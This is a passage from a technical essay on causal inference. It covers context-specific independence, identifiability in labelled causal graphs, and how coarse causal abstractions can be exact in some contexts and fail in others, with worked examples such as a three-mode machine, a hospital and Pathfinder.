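Overall, 30% recover. But 80% of the patients who get the drug are robust, so 50% of treated patients recover, compared with about 21% of untreated ones. The back-door formula treats this difference as an effect of the drug and gives

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

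This is wrong even with unlimited data. Adjusting for the hospital doesn't block the path through L, which is open at hospital 1 whenever X is known.

Sometimes one context is enough to identify the effect. In another example from Tikka and colleagues, an observed variable W affects Y only through X, and the arrow from the hidden cause to X is vacuous when W = 1. The effect of X on Y is then P(Y | X, W = 1). W = 1 works as a natural experiment, much as hospital 0 would if hospitals differed only in how they assign the drug.

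### The rules of the calculus

Tikka and colleagues propose CSI-calculus, which has eight rules. Rule 1 lets us add or drop an observation when a context-specific independence allows it. Rules 2 to 4 are the ordinary probability operations of summing over a variable, conditioning on a variable, and multiplying a conditional probability by the probability of its condition. Rule 5 gives the probability of one value of a yes/no variable by subtracting the probability of the other value from the total.

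The last three rules move between single contexts and general formulas. If we have an expression for Z = 0 and another for Z = 1, Rule 6 combines them into one that covers both. Rules 7 and 8 take a formula that holds for every value of Z and apply it to one value. In the hospital example, we apply Rule 1 separately at each hospital, multiply by the hospital's share of patients, combine the two cases with Rule 6, and sum over A.

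CSI-calculus contains do-calculus as a special case. Each of the three do-calculus rules depends on an independence between Y and either an observation or a switch, in a context where some switches are already on. Since a switch is a variable in the labelled graph like any other, Rule 1 of CSI-calculus covers all three.

Applying the rules by hand is impractical for most graphs. *Causal Effect Identification with Context-specific Independence Relations of Control Variables* (Mokhtarian, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2021) lists two derivations, one with seven steps and one with eight, for a small example whose answer has the same form as the hospital formula. At each step, many other rules also applied. Tikka and colleagues therefore wrote a program that starts from the observed distribution, derives whatever it can, and works first on the expressions that look closest to the target. Tikka's package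 *dosearch* (2025) includes this search.

### Why no fast method can settle every case

An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether an effect is identifiable in an unlabelled graph. Tikka and colleagues prove that deciding non-identifiability is NP-hard when the graph has labels, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for that case unless P = NP.

Their proof translates 3-SAT into the question of whether P(Y | do(X)) follows from P(X, Y). The chain of arrows that represented a logical formula in the previous section shows how this can work. The chain now runs from X to Y, the variables between them and the yes/no variables that control the chain are hidden, and X and Y share a hidden common cause. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the chain is broken in every context, so X never affects Y and P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y). If some assignment satisfies it, X may affect Y in that context,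 and P(X, Y) is not enough to separate this influence from that of the hidden cause. The effect is therefore non-identifiable exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the hospital example takes only a few lines. In practice, the theorem means a general program has to be slow on some graphs or give up on them. Tikka and colleagues tested their program on random graphs with seven to nine variables and a 30-minute limit. *On the Granularity of Causal Effect Identifiability* gave that program five minutes, and the program ran out of time on most graphs with 15 or more variables.

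Any formula the program returns is correct, but when it finds none, the effect may still be identifiable, because nobody has shown that the eight rules are complete. However, the search is complete for graphs whose only labels come from the switches, because it contains do-calculus.

### Solving each context separately

Mokhtarian and colleagues prove that if the context variables are observed and have no parents, we can run a fast standard algorithm on the graph for each context and average the answers. An effect is then identifiable from the labelled graph if and only if it is identifiable in the graph for every context. The hospital meets both conditions. Since nothing in the model affects it, an intervention on another variable cannot change the weights in the average. Mokhtarian and colleagues' program took about 0.02 seconds on graphs with 100 variables, while the general search sometimes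 took half an hour on graphs with ten. The number of contexts grows exponentially with the number of context variables, so the method is fast only when there are few of them.

In general, an effect can be identifiable in every context's graph and still not be identifiable overall, as Tikka and colleagues show. *On the Granularity of Causal Effect Identifiability* has an example in which the context is the treatment itself. X affects Z, Z affects Y, and a hidden U affects all three, except that U does not affect Z when X = 1. If we want P(Y | do(X = 1)) and delete the vacuous arrow, we get a graph for which a well-known solution exists, the front-door formula:

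Σ_z P(z | X = 1) Σ_x′ P(Y | x′, z) P(x′).

The inner sum runs over both values of X, so it uses data from X = 0, where U does affect Z and the simplified graph is false. Two models can match on everything observable and still give different effects. For anyone who wants to use a causal model within one context only, I think the most important warning in this literature is that a graph can be right for that context while a formula derived from it depends on data from outside.

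The same work shows that an effect may be identifiable for some values of the variables and not for others, which never happens with an unlabelled graph. In its example, a company ignores an employee's degree when it sets entry-level salaries. Age and degree are unobserved. We can work out how having at least ten years of experience would change the probability of being in an entry-level job with low pay, but not the probability of being in a senior job with low pay.

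We may also need to know that a list of contexts is complete. In a model of flight delays, a hidden country of departure affects X only on flights that are not short and Y only on flights that are not long. The effect of X on Y is identifiable if every flight is either short or long, but not if there might be a third category, because the hidden country could affect both variables there.

de Aguas, Henckel and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference amid Missingness-Specific Independencies and Mechanism Shifts*, apply labelled graphs to real data on medication for ADHD and school tests in Norway. Parents and doctors can take a child's earlier test score into account only if the child sat the test, so the arrow from score to medication is vacuous when the score is missing. There are then two effects to estimate: the one we would see if every child had sat the first test, and the one in the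 world as it is, with its gaps. Medication seems to have had a small effect on later scores, and the missing tests shifted it slightly.

### What we have to know beforehand

All these results take the causal graph and its labels as given. *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) describes labels as constraints that rule out models. An effect is non-identifiable if two of the remaining models agree on the data but disagree on the effect, so ruling out models can make an effect identifiable but can't make an identifiable one non-identifiable. But a false label may rule out the true model, and the formula will then give a wrong answer without any sign of the error.

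Some labels are hard to check because they involve hidden variables. Under the label for hospital 1, the drug makes no difference to either robust or frail patients. The records don't show who is robust, and they seem to contradict the label, since treated patients recover more than twice as often as untreated ones. One would have to learn about the resistance some other way, for instance from a laboratory. Other labels can be learned from data under suitable conditions.

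The distribution must also be positive, meaning that every combination of values has a nonzero probability. If hospital 0 never gave anyone the drug, P(Y | A = 0, X = 1) would be undefined and the formula could not be used. Tikka and colleagues require positivity for all variables, including hidden ones, which excludes any graph in which one variable is an exact function of others. Their theorems therefore don't apply to a graph that contains HDL, LDL and the three-level cholesterol total from the earlier example. That total is defined as low only when HDL and LDL are both low, so a low total with high HDL has probability zero. The calculus can describe interventions within the high-level model or within the low-level model, but the link between them needs separate treatment because an abstraction map always makes high-level variables functions of low-level ones.

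## When is a coarse concept exact in one context and wrong in another?

A study of aspirin might record whether people took it, but not whether the dose was 300, 400, 500 or 600 mg. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) shows that leaving out the dose loses nothing if, for any given person, every dose leads to the same outcome. Statisticians know this condition as part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption". Suppose that any of these doses cures a mild headache but only 500 mg or more cures a severe one. "Took aspirin" is then an exact description of the treatment for people with mild headaches, but an ambiguous one for people with severe headaches.

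The abstract invariance condition is the general form of this requirement. It allows a map to merge two low-level states only if every block's responses to the two states map to the same high-level value. Xia and Bareinboim prove that an exact high-level model exists if and only if the low-level model, or another model with the same counterfactual predictions, meets the condition. We can then build the high-level model mechanically. To find how a high-level variable responds to its causes, we pick any low-level state that fits the high-level values of those causes, apply the low-level functions, and apply τ to the result. The condition guarantees that every such state gives the same answer.

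This condition covers every state at once, while the aspirin example needs a version for a single context. The derivation below, which does not come from a paper, combines Xia and Bareinboim's condition with the definition of CSI by Boutilier and colleagues.

### The condition in one context

Let X be the block of low-level variables behind a concept, τ(X) the concept, and E its effects. Let C be a context variable that interventions on X do not affect. (If they did affect it, do(x) and do(x′) could bring different cases into the same context, and comparing them would be misleading.) The concept meets the condition in the context C = c if

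whenever τ(x) = τ(x′), P(E | do(x), C = c) = P(E | do(x′), C = c).

For a coarse concept to be exact in a context, any two ways of giving it a particular value must have the same effects in that context. They may have different effects in other contexts.

To see that this is a context-specific independence, we turn on the intervention switch I_X from the previous section and let an experimenter choose X at random, giving every value a nonzero probability.

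1. Because the choice is random, observing X = x is as good as setting it: P(E | X = x, I_X = 1, c) = P(E | do(x), c).
2. We add the concept to the model as a variable, T = τ(X). Since X determines T, learning T as well as X changes nothing, so P(E | X = x, T = τ(x), I_X = 1, c) is also equal to P(E | do(x), c).
3. By the condition, this probability is the same for every x that gives T the same value. It is therefore equal to the average over those values of X, which is P(E | T, I_X = 1, c).

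Putting these together,

P(E | X, T, I_X = 1, c) = P(E | T, I_X = 1, c).

In other words, E is independent of X given T, in the context where the switch is on and C = c. For example, once we know that someone with a mild headache took aspirin, knowing the dose doesn't help us further predict whether the headache will go away. Conversely, if the independence holds, any two values of X with the same T must have the same effects, because both give the probability on the right-hand side. So the condition and the independence are equivalent.

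The switch has to be on because X and E may share hidden causes in ordinary data. Xia and Bareinboim describe a drug that patients take in two doses. It works only for patients who take both doses and come from a wealthy background, and wealthy people are also more likely to take both. About 85% of those who complete the treatment recover, but only 50% would recover if everyone had to complete it. Merging the two doses into one variable, "completed treatment", meets the condition here, so an exact high-level model exists. But a high-level model fitted to the observed recoveries without allowing for wealth predicts 85% recovery whether patients complete the treatment on their own or are made to.

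### Dropping a variable and merging its values

Suppose X consists of two variables, X₁ and X₂, and τ keeps X₁ and drops X₂. The independence then means that X₂ makes no difference to E once we know X₁ and the context. If X₁ and X₂ are both parents of E, this is the test for whether the edge from X₂ to E is vacuous. A vacuous edge is therefore the special case in which the coarse concept leaves out a whole variable, as we can leave out the weather when the air conditioning is on.

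Many concepts merge states without leaving out any variable. A total is the same for 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, although it depends on both numbers. This merging resembles Geiger and Heckerman's subset independence, in which two values of one variable have the same effect. Labels on the arrows between low-level variables cannot show this merging.

We could add T to the graph, with arrows X → T → E and a direct arrow from X to E for whatever T leaves out. The concept is exact in the contexts where we can delete the direct arrow. But we can't test the two arrows into E one at a time. Since X determines T, the arrow from T to E would test as vacuous in every context, and deleting it along with the direct arrow would disconnect E from X.

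### When equal probabilities are not enough

The condition above compares probabilities. Xia and Bareinboim's original condition is stricter because it compares outcomes for every setting of the background variables. The difference matters when a hidden cause affects both X and E.

Suppose the hidden cause is a fair coin. X is 1 on heads and 2 on tails, and Y is 1 if X matches the coin and 0 otherwise. If nobody intervenes, Y is always 1. If we force X to be 1, or force it to be 2, Y is 1 only half the time. The two interventions have the same effect on the probability of Y, so we might merge 1 and 2 into one value, t. The merged variable is then always t, yet forcing it to be t lowers the probability that Y is 1 from 1 to ½, which can't happen in a structural causal model.

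Ibeling and Icard give a similar example with a single individual. It violates composition, the principle that forcing a variable to take a value it would have had anyway changes nothing. They prove that any model in their general framework that violates composition is an abstraction of a more detailed model that satisfies it. A violation may therefore be a sign that a concept has merged states with different effects.

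The safe version of the condition requires do(x) and do(x′) to have the same outcome in every background setting where C = c. Equal probabilities are enough to predict interventions if X and E have no hidden common cause and the causes of X affect E only through X.

### The causes of the concept

A high-level model may also have to predict how the concept responds to its own causes. Let Z be these causes and σ the map that makes them coarser. The matching condition is

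whenever σ(z) = σ(z′), P(T | do(z), C = c) = P(T | do(z′), C = c).

Here we assume that Z does not affect C either. The condition concerns T, not X, so two merged causes may produce different low-level states as long as they give the concept the same probabilities. The condition holds automatically if σ merges no causes. Xia and Bareinboim do not need a separate condition for causes, because their condition applies to every block, including the concept's own.

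### A machine with three modes

Imagine a machine with two dials, A and B, each of which we can set to 0, 1 or 2. It also has a display Y, a lamp W and a mode C. The last three columns of the table give the display and the lamp for three settings of the dials, written (A, B).

| Mode | Display | Lamp is on if | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0 | A + B | A + B > 2 | 3, on | 3, on | 1, off |
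| C = 1 | A − B | A − B > 0 | 1, on | −1, off | 1, on |
| C = 2 | A + B | A − B > 0 | 3, on | 3, off | 1, on |

The settings (2, 1) and (1, 2) have the same total, 3. The settings (2, 1) and (1, 0) have the same difference, 1.

In mode 0, the display and the lamp depend only on the total, so any two settings with the same total, such as (2, 1) and (1, 2), have the same effects. The total is therefore an exact concept in this mode. The difference is not exact, because (2, 1) and (1, 0) have the same difference but different effects.

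In mode 1, the difference determines both effects instead. The pairs (2, 1) and (1, 2) have the same sum, but they give opposite readings on the display, and only (2, 1) turns on the lamp.

Neither concept works in mode 2, because the total is right only for the display and the difference only for the lamp. Total cholesterol had the same weakness, since it could be a good causal variable for one disease and a bad one for another.

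The coarsest concept that works in a context merges two settings exactly when they have the same effects there. Any other concept works in that context if it never merges settings that this one keeps separate. The nine settings of the dials reduce to five values in each of modes 0 and 1, but to eight in mode 2, where only (1, 1) and (0, 2) have the same effects.

A single concept that worked in both mode 0 and mode 1 would have to determine both the total and the difference. These two numbers together determine A and B, so the concept would need all nine values and would be no coarser than the pair A and B. If the concept can change with the mode, five values are enough in each mode.

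Turning either dial changes the reading in every mode, so neither dial's arrow to the display is vacuous in any mode, and neither arrow would have a label in a labelled graph. (The arrow from the mode to the display would have one, because the mode makes no difference to the reading when B = 0.) The right concept can therefore change with the context even when every variable behind it matters in every context.

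In Xia and Bareinboim's simplified cholesterol model, total cholesterol fails as before, but LDL minus HDL works. The difference merges only "both low" with "both high", and the probability of heart disease is .1 in either case. Their model has only one context, so the difference is simply the better concept.

We can also use the machine to test the condition on causes. Suppose a red button sets the dials to (2, 1) and a green button sets them to (1, 2). In mode 0 we can merge the buttons into one cause, because both produce a total of 3. In mode 1 the concept is the difference, which is 1 after the red button and −1 after the green one, so we have to treat the buttons as separate causes.

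This gives two abstractions, each valid in one mode. In mode 0, the high-level model has a total T, with Y = T and the lamp on if T > 2. In mode 1, it has a difference D, with Y = D and the lamp on if D > 0. In both modes, an allowed intervention on the total or difference must set both dials together. Setting A to 2 and leaving B alone could produce a total of 2, 3 or 4, so under Beckers and Halpern's rule for ω it does not correspond to setting the total.

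Restricting the interventions can also make a concept exact. If we always keep B at 0, the total and the difference both equal A, and either one works in all three modes. Beckers and Halpern give a similar example with three independent yes/no variables, X₁, X₂ and X₃. One high-level variable is true if X₁ or X₃ is true, and the other is true if X₂ or X₃ is true. Forcing X₃ to be false can make both high-level variables less likely to be true, but Beckers and Halpern's rule matches this intervention with doing nothing in the high-level model, so the abstraction fails. If every allowed intervention sets X₃ to false, the high-level variables are just X₁ and X₂, so the abstraction is valid in what this section calls the context X₃ = false.

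### Approximate abstraction: one model and an error

An exact match is hard to achieve, even within a single context. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) argues that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. Its main example is a climate study by Chalupka and colleagues, which looked for coarse descriptions of Pacific winds and sea temperatures. Any two wind patterns with the same coarse description were supposed to have the same coarse effect on temperature. The study found a useful model, in which one temperature state corresponded to El Niño, but its predictions were not exact.

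To measure the error, Beckers and colleagues take a low-level intervention, work out its result in the detailed model and apply τ. They then measure the distance between this state and the prediction of the high-level model. In the version for models without probabilities, the error is the largest distance for any intervention and any background setting. With probabilities, they average over the background settings and take the worst intervention. If we leave out the step that matches the background variables of the two models, the error is

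max over i of Σᵤ P(u) × d(τ(result of i given u), prediction for ω(i)).

An error of zero means that the abstraction is exact.

The average can hide a context in which the concept fails. Suppose that the machine is in mode 0 on 99% of occasions and in mode 1 on the other 1%, and that we treat the mode as a background variable. Our high-level model always predicts that the display will show the total. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the researcher, so let the distance be the gap between the predicted reading and the actual one. In mode 0 the gap is always zero. In mode 1 it is

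(A + B) − (A − B) = 2B,

so the prediction is wrong whenever B is above 0. The worst interventions set B to 2, which gives a gap of 4. The overall error is

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.04.

Suppose a second machine has no modes and its display always reads 0.04 too high, so its error is also 0.04. For most purposes we could use its total without worrying. On the machine with modes, the total is exact 99% of the time and may be badly wrong the rest of the time, and we can tell from the mode which to expect.

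If the average error across contexts is α, the error in a context with probability p can be as large as α/p, so a small average error still allows a large error in a rare context.

Some of the other measures in the paper distinguish the two machines. The largest possible error is 4 for the machine with modes and 0.04 for the other. Beckers and colleagues also define the probability that the error exceeds a chosen size. For errors of at least 1, the worst-case probability is 1% for the machine with modes and zero for the other. This probability shows how often the concept fails, but neither measure shows that the total is exact in mode 0 and wrong only in mode 1. To find that out, we have to calculate the error separately in each mode, which gives 0 in mode 0 and 4 in mode 1.

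A further version also averages over the different ways of carrying out a high-level intervention, weighted by how likely each one is. This is sensible, because a model of room temperature shouldn't have to cover a room that averages 70°F with one corner superheated and the rest freezing. Nobody heats a room that way, and a heater with a fan makes such a distribution unlikely.

This works as long as mode 1 stays rare. If mode 1 becomes as common as mode 0, the error of our model rises from 0.04 to 2, even though the machine is the same. The total is exact in mode 0 regardless of how common each mode is.

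*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) makes the dependence on frequencies explicit. It evaluates an abstraction over specified sets of interventions and environments, where an environment is a probability distribution over the background variables. It calls this pair of sets an "abstraction context", which differs from our use of "context". We could express the local validity of the total in this framework by including only environments in which the machine is in mode 0. If the set also includes environments with other modes, averaging the error over all of them can again hide a local failure.

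Beckers and colleagues also prove that if each high-level variable has its own block, an approximate abstraction is always an exact abstraction of some other low-level model, which differs from the real one only in its equations. For our machine, that other model could be one in which mode 1 has the same wiring as mode 0. Approximate abstraction lets us keep one model and one concept everywhere and compare imperfect models on a common scale. But we lose the information about where the model can be trusted, unless we report the error for each context.

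### Projected abstraction: one concept and added noise

Xia and Bareinboim's projected abstractions, from the insurance example, also keep one concept everywhere, but they make the predictions uncertain instead of accepting wrong ones. Xia and Bareinboim split each low-level variable into a part that the high-level model keeps and a part that it treats as an unobserved background variable. For the machine, the first part is the total T, and the second is the remaining detail N, which identifies the dial setting that produced that total.

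Setting the total to 3 now means choosing (2, 1) or (1, 2) at random, each with the probability it has without intervention, given the total and the causes of the dials. Suppose that operators who want a total of 3 use (2, 1) 90% of the time, whatever the mode. The high-level model then predicts that the display will show 1 with probability .9 and −1 with probability .1 in mode 1, and 3 with certainty in mode 0.

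| Model | Display in mode 0 if we set the total to 3 | Display in mode 1 if we set the total to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The machine itself | 3 | 1 or −1, depending on the dials |
| Total, valid only in mode 0 | 3 | No prediction |
| Approximate abstraction | 3 | 3, which is wrong |
| Projected abstraction | 3 | 1 with probability .9, −1 with probability .1 |

The missing detail also changes the causal graph. In mode 1 with a total of 3, the lamp is on exactly when the display shows 1, because both depend on which dial is higher. The total doesn't explain this connection, so the high-level graph needs a hidden common cause of the display and the lamp. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such connections, and another rule that adds an arrow from each cause of the concept to each of its effects, as between the insurance company and the claim.

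They prove that, with these additions, the high-level model gives consistent answers to every question we can ask in its terms, including counterfactual ones. In one experiment, they reduced colored images of handwritten digits to whether the shade was light or dark, and estimated how the shade affected a label for the color. A neural network that used the graph without the extra arrow never learned the right answer, however much data it had. With the extra arrow, the error fell as the data grew, and it was lower than for a network that worked with the full images.

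The drawback is that intervening on the concept now means setting the total to 3 in the way people usually do, rather than in any way you like. The prediction for mode 1 is therefore right for a typical operator but wrong for one who always uses (1, 2), and it changes if people's habits change.

The insurance example shows how much the success rate can depend on such weights. The model makes the two companies equally common, so putting everyone on a cheap plan would give a success rate of .5. The paper's calculation gives .596 because it weights the companies .7 and .3.

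I think projected abstraction is the better choice when someone needs an answer in every context and the usual ways of acting are stable. It is a poor choice when the person acting can choose the low-level details, or when a small chance of the opposite effect would be unacceptable. In those cases it is more useful to know that the concept has no single effect in the context at hand.

Splitting the dials into T and N also makes it simpler to state when a concept is exact. Since T and N together determine the dials, we only need to check whether N still affects the display and the lamp once we know T. The total is exact in a context if the arrows from N to its effects are vacuous there. Labels on the original variables could not show the merging of states, but now merging them just means dropping N. The arrow from N to the display is vacuous for every total in modes 0 and 2, while the arrow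 from N to the lamp is vacuous for every total only in mode 0.

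## What happens to a concept outside its context?

When the air conditioning in a house is off, the thermostat still has a setting, but changing it from 18 to 25 degrees doesn't affect the rooms. Other concepts can't be given a value at all outside their context. If a bank asks tenants what the home they own is worth, no number would be correct, because they don't own one. A concept can also apply in both contexts but refer to a different thing in each. "The temperature that governs the rooms" is the thermostat setting when the air conditioning is on and the outdoor temperature when it is off.

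Data alone can make these cases look alike. If a clerk enters a home value of 0 for every tenant, an analyst may mistake "no home" for "a worthless home". Trying to set the concept's value is a better way to tell the cases apart.

| Outside its context, the concept has | Example | What happens if we try to set it |
|---|---|---|
| A value but no influence | Thermostat setting, with the air conditioning off | We succeed, and the rooms do not change |
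| No value | Worth of a tenant's own home | There is nothing to set unless the tenant buys a home, which changes the context |
| A value that comes from other variables | Temperature that governs the rooms | We succeed, but we have to act on something else |

Of the three cases, a labelled graph can represent only the one where the thermostat has no influence, because each of its variables has a value in every state and always stands for the same quantity. We have to change the abstraction map to represent the other two.

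A concept can also keep its value but lose its definite effect. This happened to the sum of dials A and B in the mode where only their difference mattered. A modeller can then declare the sum undefined in that mode.

### Leaving a concept undefined

Geiger and colleagues let τ be undefined for some low-level states and ω be undefined for some low-level interventions. τ must still map at least one low-level state to each high-level state, and ω must map at least one low-level intervention to each high-level intervention. The equation between the two models must hold for every intervention on which ω is defined.

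In the bank example, let τ be defined only for owners, recording whether the home is cheap or expensive and whether the bank grants the loan. Renovating a home moves an owner between states where τ is defined, so we can check the equation. Selling the home and renting moves the applicant to a state where τ is undefined. If ω is also undefined for the sale, the high-level model makes no prediction about it and there is nothing to check. But if ω gives the sale a high-level counterpart, the left-hand side of the equation contains a state with no image under τ, and we need a rule for judging whether the equation holds.

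By default, Geiger and colleagues count the equation as false when an intervention leads outside the domain of τ. One such intervention makes the whole abstraction fail, so the modeller has to remove that intervention from the domain of ω. They mention an alternative formula, which requires only that every low-level outcome have an image among the high-level outcomes. It gives the same result whenever an intervention has a single outcome, and is more lenient only for models with feedback loops, where an intervention can have several.

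Their other alternative is to map every undefined state to a special value, written ⊥. The equation can then hold for the sale, provided the high-level model also ends up in ⊥. So the default rule suits a model meant only for owners, while ⊥ suits a model that should also predict when the concept stops applying.

Since τ maps a whole low-level state to a whole high-level state, the special value ⊥ replaces all of the high-level state, including the bank's decision, even though that decision is well defined for tenants. An alternative is to add the value "no home" to the one variable that needs it and leave the other variables unchanged.

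The abstract invariance condition still applies to the extra value, so all the low-level states that we merge into "no home" must have the same effects. They do if the bank treats everyone without a home alike. If it treats tenants differently from people who live with their parents, "no home" is ambiguous in the same way as a medium cholesterol total.

In a constructive abstraction, τ determines ω, and under the default rule an intervention has a counterpart only if τ covers every state compatible with it. Doing nothing is compatible with every state, including those of tenants, which τ does not cover, so it has no counterpart. We can avoid this by restricting the low-level model to owners before we define τ, which is the form a locally valid abstraction takes. Then τ covers every state in the restricted model, and doing nothing in that model corresponds to doing nothing in the high-level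 model.

Partial maps also let us make a concept look valid by excluding the cases where it fails. Suppose we leave the total in the cholesterol table undefined for people with high HDL and low LDL, which removes the diet that refuted the concept. A medium total can then arise only from high LDL, and the total becomes an exact cause of heart disease, with probabilities of .4, .8 and .3. The total still takes all three high-level values, so the map meets the surjectivity requirement. Beckers and Halpern rule out such exclusions by requiring τ to be defined on every state. Anyone who drops that requirement should state the context in terms of some other variable before seeing where the concept fails.

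### Two features that a pathologist never compared

People often leave concepts out of consideration, and the researchers who built Pathfinder had to work out what this means for a probability model. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) describes Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. It covers more than 60 diseases and more than 100 findings. An early version assumed that the findings were independent given the disease. Heckerman and an expert later tried to draw a single network that included the dependencies among the findings, but failed.

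Geiger and Heckerman (Dan Geiger, not the Atticus Geiger who writes on causal abstraction) report one reason. To draw the network, the pathologist had to judge whether, given any disease, seeing feature x would change the chance of seeing feature y. The pathologist sometimes replied, "I've never thought about these two features at the same time before." Feature x mattered only within one group of diseases and feature y only within another, and the pathologist never confused the two groups.

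The expert must answer this question when building a Bayesian multinet, because each of its networks must include every variable. A similarity network avoids the question by using small networks, each for a group of hypotheses that people might confuse. Each network contains only the features that help to distinguish the hypotheses in its group.

For the guard who expects spies, visitors, workers and executives, the groups are {spy, visitor}, {visitor, worker} and {worker, executive}. Limousines appear only in the network for workers and executives. Gender and badges appear only in the other two networks, because executives wear badges just as workers do.

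These groups have to overlap, whereas the blocks of a multinet never do. Suppose we kept only {spy, visitor} and {worker, executive}. Gender and badges do not help to separate workers from executives, so that pair's network would omit them. We would then lose the fact that women workers wear badges more often than men, because no other network would contain it.

The overlap also lets us compare frequencies across groups. Suppose spies make up a tenth of {spy, visitor}, visitors a quarter of {visitor, worker}, and executives a tenth of {worker, executive}. Then there are nine visitors for every spy, three workers for every visitor, and one executive for every nine workers, so the ratio of spies to visitors to workers to executives is 1 : 9 : 27 : 3. Without the middle group, we could compare spies with visitors and workers with executives, but not spies with workers.

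Because the networks overlap, we can infer facts about features that a network leaves out. Limousines are missing from the network for spies and visitors because the two arrive in limousines equally often, and from the network for visitors and workers for the same reason. In the remaining network, workers never arrive in a limousine, so spies never do either. Geiger and Heckerman prove that chains of inference like this always recover the probability of each hypothesis given any findings, as long as no hypothesis has probability zero. They also give a procedure that turns a similarity network into a multinet by filling in the missing variables, so the expert can work with the shorter similarity network while the computer uses the full multinet.

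Heckerman and the expert used a similarity network to build the model for the whole domain in about 40 hours. A companion method for entering the probabilities cut the number the expert had to supply from 75,000 to 14,000.

The features that the pathologist ignored are like the thermostat, not the tenant's home, because each still has a value in every patient. Leaving one out of a network means claiming that it is equally probable under all the diseases in that group. One cannot make that claim about a concept with no value. When someone says that a concept "doesn't come up" in some context, it is worth asking whether it still has a value there. Pathfinder is good evidence that experts can reason well with a different short list of concepts in each context, but it gives no example of a concept that lacks a value.

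People who leave features out may forget them, and the overlap helps here too. Geiger and Heckerman imagine that workers and executives arrive smiling while spies and visitors look serious. Nobody would think of smiles when comparing spies with visitors, or workers with executives, but they would when comparing visitors with workers.

### Density at a place

In the remaining case, a concept keeps its meaning while the low-level variables behind it change. John Wentworth's *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a review of Beckers and Halpern's paper, gives fluids as an example. One can describe a fluid by the position and momentum of every particle, or by the density of mass and momentum at every place. The two descriptions contain the same information, but their causal structure differs. A particle may collide with any other, and nobody knows in advance which ones will come near it, but a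 place interacts only with neighbouring places.

Suppose three particles are in a tube with left, middle and right sections. The momentum in the left section is the sum of the momenta of whichever particles are there. A fixed formula for this sum has to depend on the positions of all three particles, and so do the formulas for the middle and right sections. The blocks of variables behind the three concepts therefore overlap completely, but constructive abstraction requires them to be separate.

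The overlap disappears if we take the particles' positions as the context. If particle 1 is on the left and particles 2 and 3 are on the right, the momentum on the left is particle 1's momentum, and the momentum on the right is the sum of the other two. In a context where particle 3 is on the left instead, its momentum belongs to the left block. Each context has its own division without overlap, but that division may last only a moment, because changing a particle's momentum changes its later position.

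Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, under some technical conditions still to be found. Wentworth thought fluids were a counterexample, and suggested letting the blocks depend on the low-level state. A later comment under the review, apparently his own, withdraws the example because the fluid model does not meet Beckers and Halpern's definition of abstraction. The model fails in at least two ways. First, the map τ must reach every high-level state, but three particles can never produce a density of three on the left and one on the right. Second, no low-level intervention sets the density at one place and leaves the others free, because the only way to guarantee a density of one on the left is to place every particle, which also fixes the density everywhere else.

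So the fluid example shows that the variables behind a concept can change with the state, but not that such a concept can belong to a strong abstraction. The same comment gives a replacement example, which we can picture as two hospital patients and two monitor screens. The cables are either straight, so that screen 1 shows patient 1, or crossed, so that screen 1 shows patient 2. The high-level model has a reading for each patient and leaves out the cables and screens. To get patient 1's reading, the map τ uses the cable arrangement to select the screen that shows patient 1, then takes the reading from that screen.

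Both readings depend on the cables, so they cannot have separate blocks. Yet every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart. To set patient 1's reading to 90, we have to choose between putting the cables straight and forcing screen 1 to 90, or crossing them and forcing screen 2 to 90. Wentworth was fairly confident in this example, though he had not ruled out that some other map between the two models is constructive. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) still treats the conjecture as open.

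### Is a family of maps only one map?

A sceptic may say that none of this needs a new kind of abstraction. If τ₀ applies when C = 0 and τ₁ when C = 1, we can define a single map that checks C first:

τ(x, c) = τ_c(x).

This is an ordinary function. The monitor example uses one, and "the temperature that governs the rooms" is another.

The objection is correct about functions, since the single map and the family of maps have the same output for any state of the house. But they differ on interventions, because the single map includes the switch in the concept.

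Let R be the temperature that governs the rooms, and suppose a timer controls the air conditioning, so the weather does not affect the switch. The thermostat can be set from 16 to 26 degrees, and the outdoor temperature ranges from −10 to 35. The block behind R now contains the switch, the thermostat and the weather. By Beckers and Halpern's rule, an intervention counts as setting R only if it leaves R with one possible value, and as doing nothing only if it leaves R with all its possible values.

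| Intervention | Values of R compatible with it | High-level counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Air conditioning on, thermostat at 20 | 20 | Set R to 20 |
| Air conditioning on | 16 to 26 | None |
| Air conditioning off | −10 to 35 | Do nothing |
| Thermostat at 20 | −10 to 35, since the air conditioning may be off | Do nothing |

Turning the air conditioning on has no counterpart. Turning it off, or setting the thermostat to 20, is worse because the rule matches it with doing nothing, even though it may change the room temperature. The equation then fails, and we have to forbid these interventions. This leaves only interventions that set the switch together with the thermostat or the weather. If we use a separate map for the context "air conditioning on", we can set the thermostat by itself, and this counts as setting R.

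The single map also makes it hard to keep the switch as a separate high-level variable. Suppose we want the model to predict the electricity bill. R can be 20 because the air conditioning is on or because the day is mild, and only the air conditioning adds to the bill. We therefore need the switch to predict the bill, but it already belongs to R's block, and blocks may not overlap. We could merge the switch and R into one variable with values such as "on, 20". But any other concept that changed with the switch would have to join the same variable, and the model would lose the separate concepts that made it readable.

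Geiger and colleagues also allow more general interventions, which replace a variable's mechanism with a new rule instead of a constant. Setting the thermostat to 20 could then correspond to the rule "R is 20 if the air conditioning is on, and otherwise follows the weather". This rule is accurate, but it refers to the switch, so the high-level model must still include it.

The sceptic's reformulation is therefore always available for states, and it works well for only reading off the concept's value. The family of maps is better for acting on the concept, because it keeps the context separate from the concept being changed.

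### Combining interventions

People usually act more than once, so it matters whether a high-level model still works when one intervention follows another. Suppose that later settings override earlier ones when both concern the same variable. Rubenstein and colleagues require only that ω preserve the order between an intervention and its extensions. Lorenz and Tull suggest a stronger and perhaps more natural requirement. Doing nothing must correspond to doing nothing, and for any two interventions i and j,

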